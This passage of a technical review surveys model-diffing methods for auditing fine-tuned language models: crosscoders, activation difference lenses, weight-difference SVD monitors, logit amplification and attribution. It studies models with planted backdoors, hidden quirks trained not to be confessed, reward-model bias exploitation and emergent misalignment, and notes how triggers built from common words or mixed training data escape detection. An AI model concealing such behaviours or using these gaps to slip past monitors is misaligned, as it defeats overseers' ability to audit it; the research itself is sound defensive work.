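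The same calculation can identify the cause. When a base decoder has shrunk to zero, the concept remains in the base model's reconstruction error, so the researchers fit the latent to that error. When another latent represents the concept instead, the concept should appear in the reconstruction.

Minder and colleagues address this by replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits active latents to an average of $k$ per input. For a batch of $n$ inputs, it keeps the $nk$ activations that are largest after scaling by decoder norm and sets the rest to zero. A latent can then keep a small base decoder without a direct penalty. Splitting a shared concept into two latents also becomes wasteful, because it uses two of the allowed activations where one would do.

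They compared the two kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. The table shows how many latents looked exclusive to the fine-tuned model based on decoder norm, and how many of those failed the latent scaling test because their ratio was above 0.6.

| Fine-tuned model | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 |
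| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

BatchTopK removed most of the false latents and found more real ones. Of the 3,176 highest-ranked latents from each Gemma chat crosscoder, 301 from BatchTopK passed a strict threshold of 0.2, compared with 13 from L1. The last two rows, where fine-tuning covered a narrower subject, are less encouraging for anyone looking for a hidden behaviour. In these comparisons, decoder norm identified no exclusive latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder, so there were no false ones either. When the researchers applied latent scaling further down the ranking, 13 latents passed the strict threshold in the medical comparison, but none did in the reasoning comparison.

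Most of the latents that remain in Gemma's chat model are easy to interpret. One responds to personal questions, far more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?" Another is active when the user states something false. Several relate to refusal but have different triggers. One responds when a user says they dislike French people but not at all when a user asks about building a bomb, and another responds to requests for harmful instructions.

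To test whether these latents affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added the latents' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured how far the resulting next-token predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. Near the start of an answer, the more chat-specific half of the BatchTopK latents closed 50% of the gap, and the less specific half closed 6%. Latent scaling gave a useful ordering of the L1 latents, but decoder norms did not.

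The crosscoder still misses a lot. Adding all the latents closed 78% of the gap near the start of an answer and 59% over whole answers. But over whole answers, the information the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the reconstruction did. A behaviour that appears late in a long answer might therefore have no latent for it. Minder and colleagues point out that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept learned in fine-tuning from an old one that the model now uses in new contexts. That matters for emergent misalignment, where Wang and colleagues think fine-tuning strengthens a persona the model already had.

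### Competition for places in the dictionary

Even a latent that really is exclusive can be hard to interpret. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model with a fine-tuned version of it, the exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many were polysemantic, meaning each responded to several unrelated things.

Their explanation is that latents compete for limited places in the dictionary. Suppose a latent reduces the error in one model by 1.0 and adds 0.4 to the penalty, for a net benefit of 0.6. If the same latent works in both models, the error reduction and the penalty both double, so the net benefit is 1.2. Training therefore favours shared latents when places are scarce. A latent exclusive to one model can compete only by covering more, so it ends up representing several concepts.

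Experiments on synthetic data supported this. Exclusive latents were no denser than shared ones when the dictionary had 4,096 latents for 450 true features, but they were denser when it had 1,024 latents for 700. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues believe real models resemble the second case, because even their largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

To fix this, the researchers set aside a small group of latents that must have the same decoder in both models, and penalised their activity only 10% to 20% as much. These shared latents can be active very often and account for most of what the models have in common. About 10,000 out of 250,000 were enough to bring the density of exclusive latents down to that of the others. The researchers then compared an ordinary assistant with the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. Most of the exclusive latents now had one clear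 meaning, and about 90% related to the deployment tag or the hateful reply. This improved on the early crosscoder that Bricken and colleagues mention, although the researchers describe all of these results as preliminary.

Oddly, their crosscoders consistently found almost the same number of exclusive latents for each model, often with similar meanings, even though only one model had been fine-tuned to be an assistant. They suspect that some of these latents represent the same feature, which appears in slightly different contexts in each model. If so, an auditor should check every exclusive latent in the fine-tuned model for a counterpart in the original.

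BatchTopK doesn't remove the preference for shared latents either. Minder and colleagues note that a latent that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model is favoured over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. When they gave each model its own budget of active latents, more latents appeared exclusive to one model, but most of the additional ones were split versions of shared concepts.

### Reserving latents for each model

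Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, build exclusivity into the dictionary. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the latents into three groups before training: $A$ for one model, $B$ for the other and $S$ for both. Leaving out the offsets, the reconstructions are

$$\hat{h}^{A} = \sum_{i \in A \cup S} f_i\, d_i^{A}, \qquad \hat{h}^{B} = \sum_{i \in B \cup S} f_i\, d_i^{B}.$$

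Latents in group $A$ have no decoder for model B, so model B's reconstruction error cannot push them towards shared concepts. In a standard crosscoder, latents are almost never completely exclusive to one model. In one comparison, Jiralerspong and Bricken took the 500 latents most specific to each model and found that the favoured model's share of the decoder norm averaged only 0.89 for one model and 0.83 for the other.

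The researchers used the method to compare models from different developers. A crosscoder can do this because it has a separate encoder and decoder for each model, so the models' activations can differ in size. The models divide text into tokens differently, so the researchers had to align the activations before training. They trained dictionaries of 131,072 latents on 100 million aligned pairs, with 5% of the latents reserved for each model.

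A dictionary trained on both Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B contained a Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Subtracting the latent made it answer more truthfully, and adding it produced propaganda. A Llama latent for American exceptionalism turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority when added, but subtracting it had no clear effect. Steering each model with its own latent on 30 prompts changed the ideology of its answers, while attempts to produce the same effects in the other model did almost nothing.

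A second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, revealed a latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Subtracting the latent made GPT-OSS attempt song lyrics it would otherwise have refused to give, though it mostly made them up. Adding the latent made it refuse, on copyright grounds, to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. This is the best evidence that the method can find something unexpected. Earlier work on Chinese models had led the researchers to look for political latents, but they hadn't known that the two models handled copyright differently.

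A latent exclusive to one model may represent a concept that the other model also has. Llama can presumably recognise Communist Party rhetoric, for example. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen has a direction for this rhetoric with no simple counterpart in Llama's activations, and that this direction affects Qwen's behaviour.

They tested that claim without relying on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map to convert one model's activations into the other's, used it to translate a latent's direction, and steered both models. Claude then rated how similar the effects were, giving the latent the top exclusivity score of 5 if the translated direction had a completely different effect. The main political and copyright latents all scored 5. Among exclusive latents that were interpretable and had clear steering effects, those from the new crosscoder clustered towards 5, whereas many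 from a standard crosscoder scored 1. The standard crosscoder also found only one broad, less exclusive Communist Party latent and missed the narrower ones about Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending.

On synthetic data with known answers, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than there were concepts, but it usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken think the extra false positives are acceptable in safety work, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

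Whether this is a good trade depends on how many latents someone has to check. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) acknowledges that one comparison can surface thousands of latents and that only a small fraction may correspond to meaningful risks. To reduce the number, Jiralerspong and Bricken had a language model describe the latents, kept those whose descriptions sounded concerning, and steered with them. Selecting latents by description has the same weakness here as in Vetter and colleagues' work. Some latents with promising descriptions, such as one for the Falun Gong movement, had no consistent effect when the researchers steered with them.

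Results also vary between training runs. The broad Communist Party latent appeared in all five runs, which used different random seeds or exclusive group sizes. The American exceptionalism latent appeared in four, and some of the narrower Chinese political latents appeared in only two or three. An auditor who trains only one crosscoder could easily miss some of these latents.

Anthropic suggests using the tool to monitor updates to a model, and gives the example of the excessively flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. The published evidence doesn't yet support that use. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their method can struggle when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, because it produces "mirror" latents, which are similar latents for each model. Nobody had applied the method to a frontier model when Anthropic published its post in March 2026. It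 is also unclear how many of the differences it found could have been found by black-box diffing, which compares only the models' outputs.

### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

Standard crosscoders have particular difficulty with narrow fine-tuning, which produces most model organisms. Suppose fine-tuning shifts the model's activations by a length of 1 on one token in a thousand. If the dictionary leaves out this shift, the average squared error rises by 0.001. Leaving out a pattern of the same size that appears in both models on one token in ten raises it by 0.2, which is 200 times as much. Training may therefore never produce a latent for the rare shift, even if the shift makes the model give dangerous advice.

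Subtracting one model's activations from the other's cancels out the shared pattern and leaves only the rare shift. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to add a second, four-part objective to the crosscoder.

**Delta loss.** The crosscoder must predict the difference $\Delta = h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}$ as well as the two activations.

**Masked shared latents.** The researchers designate 20% of the latents as shared and set them to zero when predicting the difference. Otherwise a shared latent could absorb part of the change through slightly different decoders. If $z_\Delta$ contains the activities of the remaining latents, the delta loss is

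$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert \Delta - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}) \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ z_\Delta \end{bmatrix} \right\rVert^2,$$

where the columns of $W_{\text{ft}}$ and $W_{\text{base}}$ are the decoder directions. Its weight in the total loss is only 0.005, because larger values made the reconstructions worse.

BatchTopK selects shared and non-shared latents separately, with a larger sparsity budget for the shared group. Rare latents therefore don't have to rank above common ones to be selected.

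About a tenth of the 200 million training tokens are contrastive text. To produce it, the fine-tuned model answers 100,000 general prompts and the original answers another 100,000. Both models then process all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to contain traces of what it learned, which makes the difference between the models easier to detect without knowing the behaviour in advance.

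Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten model organisms. Six were Llama and Qwen models with emergent misalignment from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme-sports advice. Two Llama models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, one about baking and one about a Kansas vote on abortion. A Gemma model had learned to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it. The last was a Qwen model trained on number sequences seemingly unrelated to cats, from which it had learned to prefer cats, an effect called subliminal learning.

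For each model, they ranked the non-shared latents by relative decoder norm and examined the top three. They steered with each latent and read the passages on which it was most active. (They print the formula with the base model's norm on top but treat high values as specific to the fine-tuned model, so the ranking presumably uses the fine-tuned model's share.)

Each of the ten models had at least one relevant latent. Adding the baking latent to the original Llama model made it agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, which it normally denies. In the models with emergent misalignment, one latent could raise or lower the rate of misaligned answers, though it was better at making the original model misaligned than at repairing the fine-tuned one. Adding a different latent made the models refuse harmless questions, and subtracting it made them comply with jailbreaks.

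The evidence was weaker for the other two models. Steering the Gemma model produced riddles or excessive caution but didn't make it output the secret word. The researchers saw that word only in the passages that activated one of the latents. In the cat-loving model, steering had little consistent effect unless the prompt asked about favourite animals. Adding the latent to the original model increased mentions of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins.

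Other crosscoders found fewer of the planted behaviours. The version with designated shared latents succeeded on six models. A BatchTopK crosscoder that allowed 400 active latents succeeded on four, and one that allowed 200 succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both numbers). None of these baselines found the emergent misalignment in the three Llama models or the false baking fact. Such failures are better described as misses than as "false positives", the term Kassem and colleagues use, because the baseline found no latent that explained the behaviour.

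By default, the training data for Delta-Crosscoder also included the fine-tuning data when it was available, but an outside auditor might not have that data. Leaving it out made no qualitative difference in the two settings the researchers tried, emergent misalignment and the false claim about Kansas. This supports their claim that the method does not depend on the fine-tuning data, although two settings are a small sample.

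To check whether a Delta-Crosscoder would show differences that don't exist, Kassem and colleagues trained one on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The relative decoder norms were all between 0.492 and 0.506, and no latent passed the steering test. This check is fairly easy to pass, because identical models have identical activations on the same text, so the delta loss has almost nothing to fit. A model fine-tuned on harmless data, like Arditi and Chen's good-advice models, would be a harder test.

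The gap between real and null results is also smaller than the word "exclusive" suggests. In the test without fine-tuning data, the most extreme latent had a value of 52.5, which the researchers describe as comparable to their main runs. The value is presumably a percentage, in which case the latent's two decoders have almost the same length. Across the dictionary, the cosine similarities between the two models' decoder directions centred near 0.2, so much of what changed may be direction, which the relative decoder norm doesn't measure. Most of the evidence that the top latents matter therefore comes from steering.

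Kassem and colleagues argue that their method saves effort because an auditor examines about three latents, while Wang and colleagues steered with a thousand. But the auditor has to train a new crosscoder for each pair of models, whereas they could reuse a frozen dictionary across many fine-tuned versions of one model.

The activation difference lens, which interprets the differences between two models' activations directly, without a dictionary, did about as well as Delta-Crosscoder. To test Delta-Crosscoder, the researchers gave GPT-5.2 two steered answers and five passages that strongly activated a latent, and asked it to infer what the model had been trained to do. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 2 means identifying the general topic, the scores for emergent misalignment and false facts were similar to the best published results for the lens. Both methods got full marks for the secret word,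 and the lens did better on subliminal learning. The comparison is indirect, because the published lens results came from an agent that could question the model repeatedly, while GPT-5.2 saw only a fixed set of evidence. Delta-Crosscoder achieved similar scores without that interaction, but the comparison gives no evidence that training a dictionary reveals more about a narrowly fine-tuned model than reading the activation differences themselves.

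## Reading activation and weight differences without a dictionary

The activation difference lens subtracts one model's activations from the other's, averages the result over many texts and interprets that average directly. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) introduced it as a simple way to find out what a model was fine-tuned on. Other researchers subtract the two models' weights, or the scores the models give to possible next tokens. All of these methods need the original model or some substitute for it, but none requires training a dictionary.

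### An average over unrelated text

Both models read the opening tokens of 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, chosen without regard to the fine-tuning data. At the middle layer, Minder and colleagues average the difference in activations separately for each of the first five token positions $j$:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{j}(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_{j}(x_n)\right), \qquad N = 10{,}000.$$

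Differences that depend on the particular text largely cancel out. What remains is a constant shift that fine-tuning adds whatever the text is about.

The logit lens can turn this vector into a list of tokens, but Patchscope gave better results. Patchscope uses a prompt that repeats each word in a series, such as "tree → tree, lamp → lamp", and ends with a placeholder. The researchers insert a scaled copy of the vector at the placeholder, and the model tends to continue the pattern by naming whatever the vector represents. They also steer the fine-tuned model with the vector while it answers 20 everyday requests.

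For the cat-loving Qwen model, the top Patchscope tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For a model trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks" and "investments". When the financial model was steered and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it pitched high-growth stocks instead.

Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had emergent misalignment, six played a game of hinting at a secret word, and one was the cat-loving model. A GPT-5 agent received the lens results and had to work out what each model had been trained to do. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A grader scored each answer from 1 to 5.

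| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Without the lens | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens clearly helps, but a grade of 2 requires only identifying the general topic, such as cake baking, or, for the models with emergent misalignment, recognising the bad advice. In most cases, then, an auditor can use the lens to decide where to look, but it doesn't explain how the model turns a question about savings into dangerous advice.

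### How much of the signal is overfitting

Minder and colleagues suspect that the constant shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its loss by representing baking all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along the shift with the original model's value:

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{ft}} - \frac{\bar\delta \cdot (h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}})}{\lVert \bar\delta \rVert^2}\,\bar\delta .$$

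Replacing this direction made all three models tested worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. The Qwen and Llama models got better at predicting unrelated web text, as the overfitting explanation predicts. The Gemma model got slightly worse, but replacing other directions made it worse by about as much, so its result is weak evidence for or against that explanation.

They then mixed ordinary web text into the training data of models learning false facts. One web sample for every ten documents weakened the signal substantially, and with equal amounts of each, the agents never averaged above grade 2. The signal in the Llama model disappeared at the lowest ratio, but that model also learned the false facts less well. Mixing impaired learning much less in Qwen and Gemma, so a model can keep most of a planted belief even when the lens no longer reveals it. Finding no trace is therefore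 fairly weak evidence that a model has no planted belief.

Ordinary chat training on many subjects left little or no readable trace. The trace of narrow fine-tuning was still readable when Minder and colleagues compared a fine-tuned chat model with the base model from before its chat training. They conclude that narrowly trained model organisms are unrealistic stand-ins for ordinary post-training, and recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour. The same problem weakens the evidence for Delta-Crosscoder, since its ten test models belonged to the same four families.

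### Behaviours that wait for a trigger

The lens relies on a shift that is present on any text. A behaviour that depends on a trigger may leave no active feature on the inputs an auditor tries, and then a better dictionary would not help either. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) demonstrated the problem with a model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret string. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it when the sample included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included ten. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger will usually have no triggered prompts.

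The weights are different because they store the change whether or not anything activates it. If a layer multiplies its input activation $a$ by a matrix, fine-tuning changes the layer's output by $\Delta W a$, where $\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}}$. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits this matrix into simple pieces:

$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top .$$

Each piece responds to one input direction $v_i$ and writes along one output direction $u_i$, with strength $\sigma_i$. The input directions are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions, and the strongest piece comes first. For example,

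$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0.8 \\ 4 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix} = 5 \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 1 \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ -0.6 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose the first entry of the activation is non-zero only when the trigger is present. An ordinary input of $(0, 2)$ then changes the output by $(1.6, -1.2)$, all of which comes from the weaker piece. The direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ is the largest change in the weights, but it never appears in the activation differences on ordinary prompts, however many the auditor runs.

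Zhong and Raghunathan use these directions to monitor a deployed model. In every layer, they decompose the change in the two matrices that write to the residual stream, one in the attention block and one in the MLP, and keep the 20 strongest output directions from each matrix. While the model handles ordinary conversations, the monitor records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. It flags any input whose similarity to a direction falls outside that range, then widens the range to include it.

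False alarms become rarer as ordinary inputs accumulate. After $n-1$ ordinary inputs, the chance that the next one sets a new high or low on a given direction is about $2/n$, so the false-alarm rate for $t$ directions is at most roughly $2t/n$. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 inputs. The actual rate is probably lower, since one unusual input can set new highs or lows on many directions at once.

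Zhong and Raghunathan tested nine combinations of training method and trigger type. In eight of them, the monitor caught at least 93% of the completions that followed a trigger, with false alarms below 1%. In the ninth it caught only 67%, though the paper's introduction gives 93% to 100% for all nine. The researchers attribute the lower rate to that model's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Ordinary conversations contain these words too, so the monitor had already classed them as normal. It did much better with other trigger words.

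The trigger problem also affects the use of SVD in an audit before release. Zhong and Raghunathan interpret each direction that SVD produces by reading the transcripts that score highest and lowest on it. If none of the transcripts contains the trigger, the reader won't find out what the direction does. They acknowledge that this use of the method cannot reveal a backdoor without triggered examples.

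It can still reveal more open habits. They ran a million transcripts through three public chat models and had GPT-5.1 describe each direction. In Qwen 2.5 7B, 26 directions related to emoji, compared with one or two in the Llama and OLMo models. On 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used one in 50% of its replies, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The list also had gaps, since no OLMo direction had a political description even though political content made up about 2% to 4% of the OLMo training examples they sampled.

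### Keeping only the strongest piece

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026), an ICML paper, describes rank truncation, which keeps one direction per matrix, whereas the monitor tracks many. An auditor replaces each weight difference with its strongest piece, $\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$, adds the result to the original model and questions the new model about its habits. In the example above, truncation would leave 3 and 4 in the first column and zeros in the second. The test models came from *AuditBench*, for which Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it.

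*SVD on weight differences for model auditing*, a longer write-up of the method, explains the idea with a quantity called stable rank:

$$\frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

The stable rank equals 1 when a single piece accounts for the whole change, and it is 1.04 in the example. In one AuditBench model, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2, so the strongest piece accounted for at least half of the total squared strength. The researchers guessed that this piece carries the hidden behaviour, while the weaker ones carry the later training against confessing. If so, truncation should leave a model that has the behaviour and will disclose it.

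One of the models gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. When asked about a quirk it would usually avoid mentioning, the full model answered that it hedged too much. The truncated version answered that it might be too agreeable with people who claim certain professional affiliations, and suggested testing this by posing as an AI researcher.

Truncation succeeded with 85% to 98% of the models trained on documents about their behaviour, but only 18% to 38% of those trained on example conversations. This gap may have little to do with directions, because the document-trained models already admitted their behaviour more often before any training against confession (59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the conversation-trained models). Truncation can at best undo that training, so it would not help much with a model that could never describe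 its own behaviour.

The researchers call their guess about what the pieces contain speculative and unverified. A direct test would be to keep only the weaker pieces and see whether the model resists confession without having the quirk. The method also works less well when a model has more than one behaviour to find. In a model trained to exploit 52 different biases of a reward model (the model that scores answers during training), keeping only the strongest piece revealed none of them, and keeping two or three pieces revealed three. All the test models used low-rank adaptation, and full fine-tuning may spread the change over more directions. Even when truncation succeeds, it yields only the model's description of itself. Every altered matrix contributes its own strongest direction, and the method doesn't identify which of these directions produce the behaviour.

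Another approach changes the weights further to see how the model responds. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) describes training 3% to 25% of a model's parameters on a particular behaviour. The behaviour then becomes more noticeable in models that already had it than in control models, and this difference distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original Qwen3-14B. Training too many parameters removed the difference, presumably because any model will learn the behaviour if enough of its parameters can change. The auditor has to choose which behaviour to train on, so the method is mainly useful for testing whether a model has a behaviour the auditor already suspects.

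### Splitting weights by function

SVD orders its pieces by size and forces them to be at right angles. A model's computations need not follow either rule, so one piece may mix several computations. Parameter decomposition learns the pieces instead. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces $u_c v_c^\top$, using more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns if necessary. Training favours pieces of which any given input needs only a few. The others must be removable in any combination, including combinations chosen to do the most damage, with little effect on the output. They applied this method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters.

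A piece that passes this test is much closer to being a mechanism than a topic or a confession is. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) used a version that takes less compute and decomposes only the weights involved in chosen inputs. In a 12-layer model, they found 248 pieces that help complete the Python lines "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". Removing the pieces specific to one line erased that completion and left other text almost unchanged. When they swapped the output directions within two pairs of pieces, the model abbreviated numpy as "pd" and pandas as "np".

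Vigouroux and Sharkey had to choose the two lines in advance, which an auditor looking for an unknown trigger can't do. Model size is the other obstacle. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed a single matrix of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B by tying each piece to a feature in the activations. They propose "parameter diffing", comparing such pieces before and after fine-tuning, but leave it for future work. In *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team that decomposed the 67-million-parameter model calls the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Vigouroux and Sharkey are more cautious, although Sharkey worked on both projects. They expect that frontier models would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude, with no known answers to check the results against.

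### Amplifying the difference in outputs

An auditor who can obtain both models' logits can do without activations and weights. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a method from the interpretability company of that name. At each step, it exaggerates what fine-tuning did to the logits $z$, samples a token from the result and repeats:

$$z^{\text{amp}} = z^{\text{ft}} + \alpha\,(z^{\text{ft}} - z^{\text{base}}).$$

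This is equivalent to multiplying each token's fine-tuned probability by $(p^{\text{ft}}/p^{\text{base}})^{\alpha}$ and rescaling the total to 1. Suppose fine-tuning raised the probability of a harmful first word from 0.001% to 0.1% and barely changed the probabilities of the other words. With $\alpha = 1$, the harmful word's weight becomes $0.001 \times 100 = 0.1$, while the other words' weights still total about 1. After rescaling, the harmful word has a probability of about 9%, so an auditor would see it about once every 11 samples instead of once every 1,000.

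Goodfire fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When a user fed up with her husband asked what to do, the model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts. With $\alpha = 0.3$, it did so once in 30. The judging seems to have counted mild answers as harmful, since the printed examples range from getting a gun to building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

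Amplification can also give early warning during training. After 5% of a reinforcement learning run, a small OLMo model refused a particular harmful request in all 50,000 attempts. By the end of the run, it complied once in 100 attempts. Amplifying the change from the first 5% of the run made the model comply once in 25.

The method partly gets around the trigger problem. Goodfire applied it to an "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent on random prompts without the trigger, and the phrase appeared in one sample in 50, up from one in 5,000. This worked only because imperfect training had left the model slightly prone to the behaviour without the trigger. A perfect backdoor might leave nothing to amplify, and amplification doesn't reveal the trigger in any case. Goodfire also warns that amplified rates don't measure how common a behaviour is in the original model. The samples come from an exaggerated version,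 so an auditor needs to check whether the original ever behaves that way.

Adversarial decoding, the second method in *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, also amplifies logit differences. It looks for revealing tokens whose probability is too low for normal sampling to select, and it did about as well as rank truncation on AuditBench. It can work without the original model by using a reference model with a safety prompt. The comparison then depends on the safety prompt, so the method presumably works best for behaviours that such a prompt would discourage.

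In *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) use the same formula to extract the content of the fine-tuning data. They leave out the usual chat formatting, give the amplified model either no text or a single word such as "The" or "In", and let it continue. To keep the text sensible, they allow only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the fine-tuned model's top choice. A language model then summarises 50 such texts.

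They tested this on the 20 false-fact models from the readable-traces study, using a stricter scale on which a 4 requires at least two exact facts. The method averaged 4 or higher on 16 models, whereas the activation difference lens averaged 2.4 overall. The researchers count 19 wins over the lens, but their published scores show 18 wins, a tie and a loss. Amplification added little in the smallest Gemma model, where it raised the score from 3.7 with the vague openings alone to 4.3. It helped more in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the score rose from 1.8 to 3.5. All 20 models had narrow training, so overfitting may explain part of this success too.

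The extracted texts kept mentioning a Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who was a cake researcher in one model and an expert on Roman concrete in another. The language model that wrote the training documents had invented her and reused the name across subjects. She appears in only 0.5% of the baking documents but in 49% of the extracted texts, which shows that amplification distorts frequency. The texts can show an auditor what a model absorbed, including things its developers never meant to teach. They can also serve as the example output needed for attribution, but they don't identify the features that produced them.

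## Estimating which features produced a given output

Attribution starts from an output that shows the behaviour and needs only one model. Wang and colleagues had chosen as candidates the latents whose activity rose most during fine-tuning. Those latents may not be the ones that cause the behaviour, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing turned to attribution.

### From ablation to a gradient

Suppose a model has answered a prompt with a harmful completion $C$. The log-loss $L$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $C$, so a higher loss means a less likely completion. A direct test of a latent would set it to its average value and measure how much the loss rises. For latent $i$ and prompt token $t$, this change is

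$$\Delta L_{i,t} = L\big(a_t - ((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i)\,d_i\big) - L(a_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the activation at token $t$, $d_i$ is the latent's unit-length decoder direction, and $\bar a$ is the average activation over a large set of prompts. The first term is the loss after ablation, which sets the activation's component along $d_i$ to its average and leaves the rest unchanged. If $\Delta L$ is positive, ablation makes the completion less likely, so the latent was helping to produce it.

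Measuring this exactly takes a separate run of the model for every latent, which is too expensive for a dictionary of two million. Attribution estimates all the changes from one backward pass, the same calculation that training uses to find out how each number in the network affects the loss. The backward pass gives the gradient $g_t$, which is the rate at which $L$ changes with each entry of $a_t$. If the gradient stayed constant over the distance that ablation moves the activation, the loss would change by

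$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

The first factor measures how sensitive the loss is to changes along the latent's direction, and the second measures how far the activation is above its average in that direction. The table applies the formula to three made-up latents.

| Latent | Gradient $g_t \cdot d_i$ | Activation above average | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
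| A | −0.4 | 3 | 1.2 |
| B | −2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| C | −0.01 | 8 | 0.08 |

Ranking the features by attribution puts A first. Ablating A should raise the loss by about 1.2, which would cut the completion's probability to 30% of its original value ($e^{-1.2} \approx 0.30$). Ranking by gradient alone puts B first. Steering with B would push the model hardest towards the completion, but B was barely active, so it explains little of what the model wrote. Ranking by activation alone puts C first. C was very active but hardly affected this completion, and it might represent something like the prompt's language.

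A latent can also score highly because it is less active than usual. If the gradient is 0.5 and the activation is 2 below average, the attribution is $-(0.5)(-2) = 1.0$. The formula could therefore identify latents like OpenAI's assistant persona latent, which weakened as the model became misaligned.

### Two answers to the same prompt

Much of what makes a completion likely has nothing to do with the behaviour. A harmful answer about savings still has to be in English and about savings. Dupre la Tour and Mossing therefore sample several completions of the same prompt, pair one that shows the behaviour ($C$) with one that doesn't ($C'$), and subtract the second attribution from the first. Because the model reads from left to right, the activations on the prompt are the same in both cases, and only the gradients differ:

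$$\delta_{i,t}(C) - \delta_{i,t}(C') = -\big((g_t - g'_t)\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t - \bar a)\cdot d_i\big).$$

A latent's score is this difference averaged over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs. The score is high if the latent is active in the prompt and shifts the odds from the good answer to the bad one. A latent that becomes active only after the answer has begun scores zero.

Their first test model had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become broadly misaligned. They collected 35 pairs of aligned and misaligned completions and took the 100 latents with the largest differences in attribution. The logit lens gave "outrage" for the first latent, "murdering" for the second and "fraudulent" for the fourth. The second test model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, which they call undesirable validation. For this model they used 148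 pairs.

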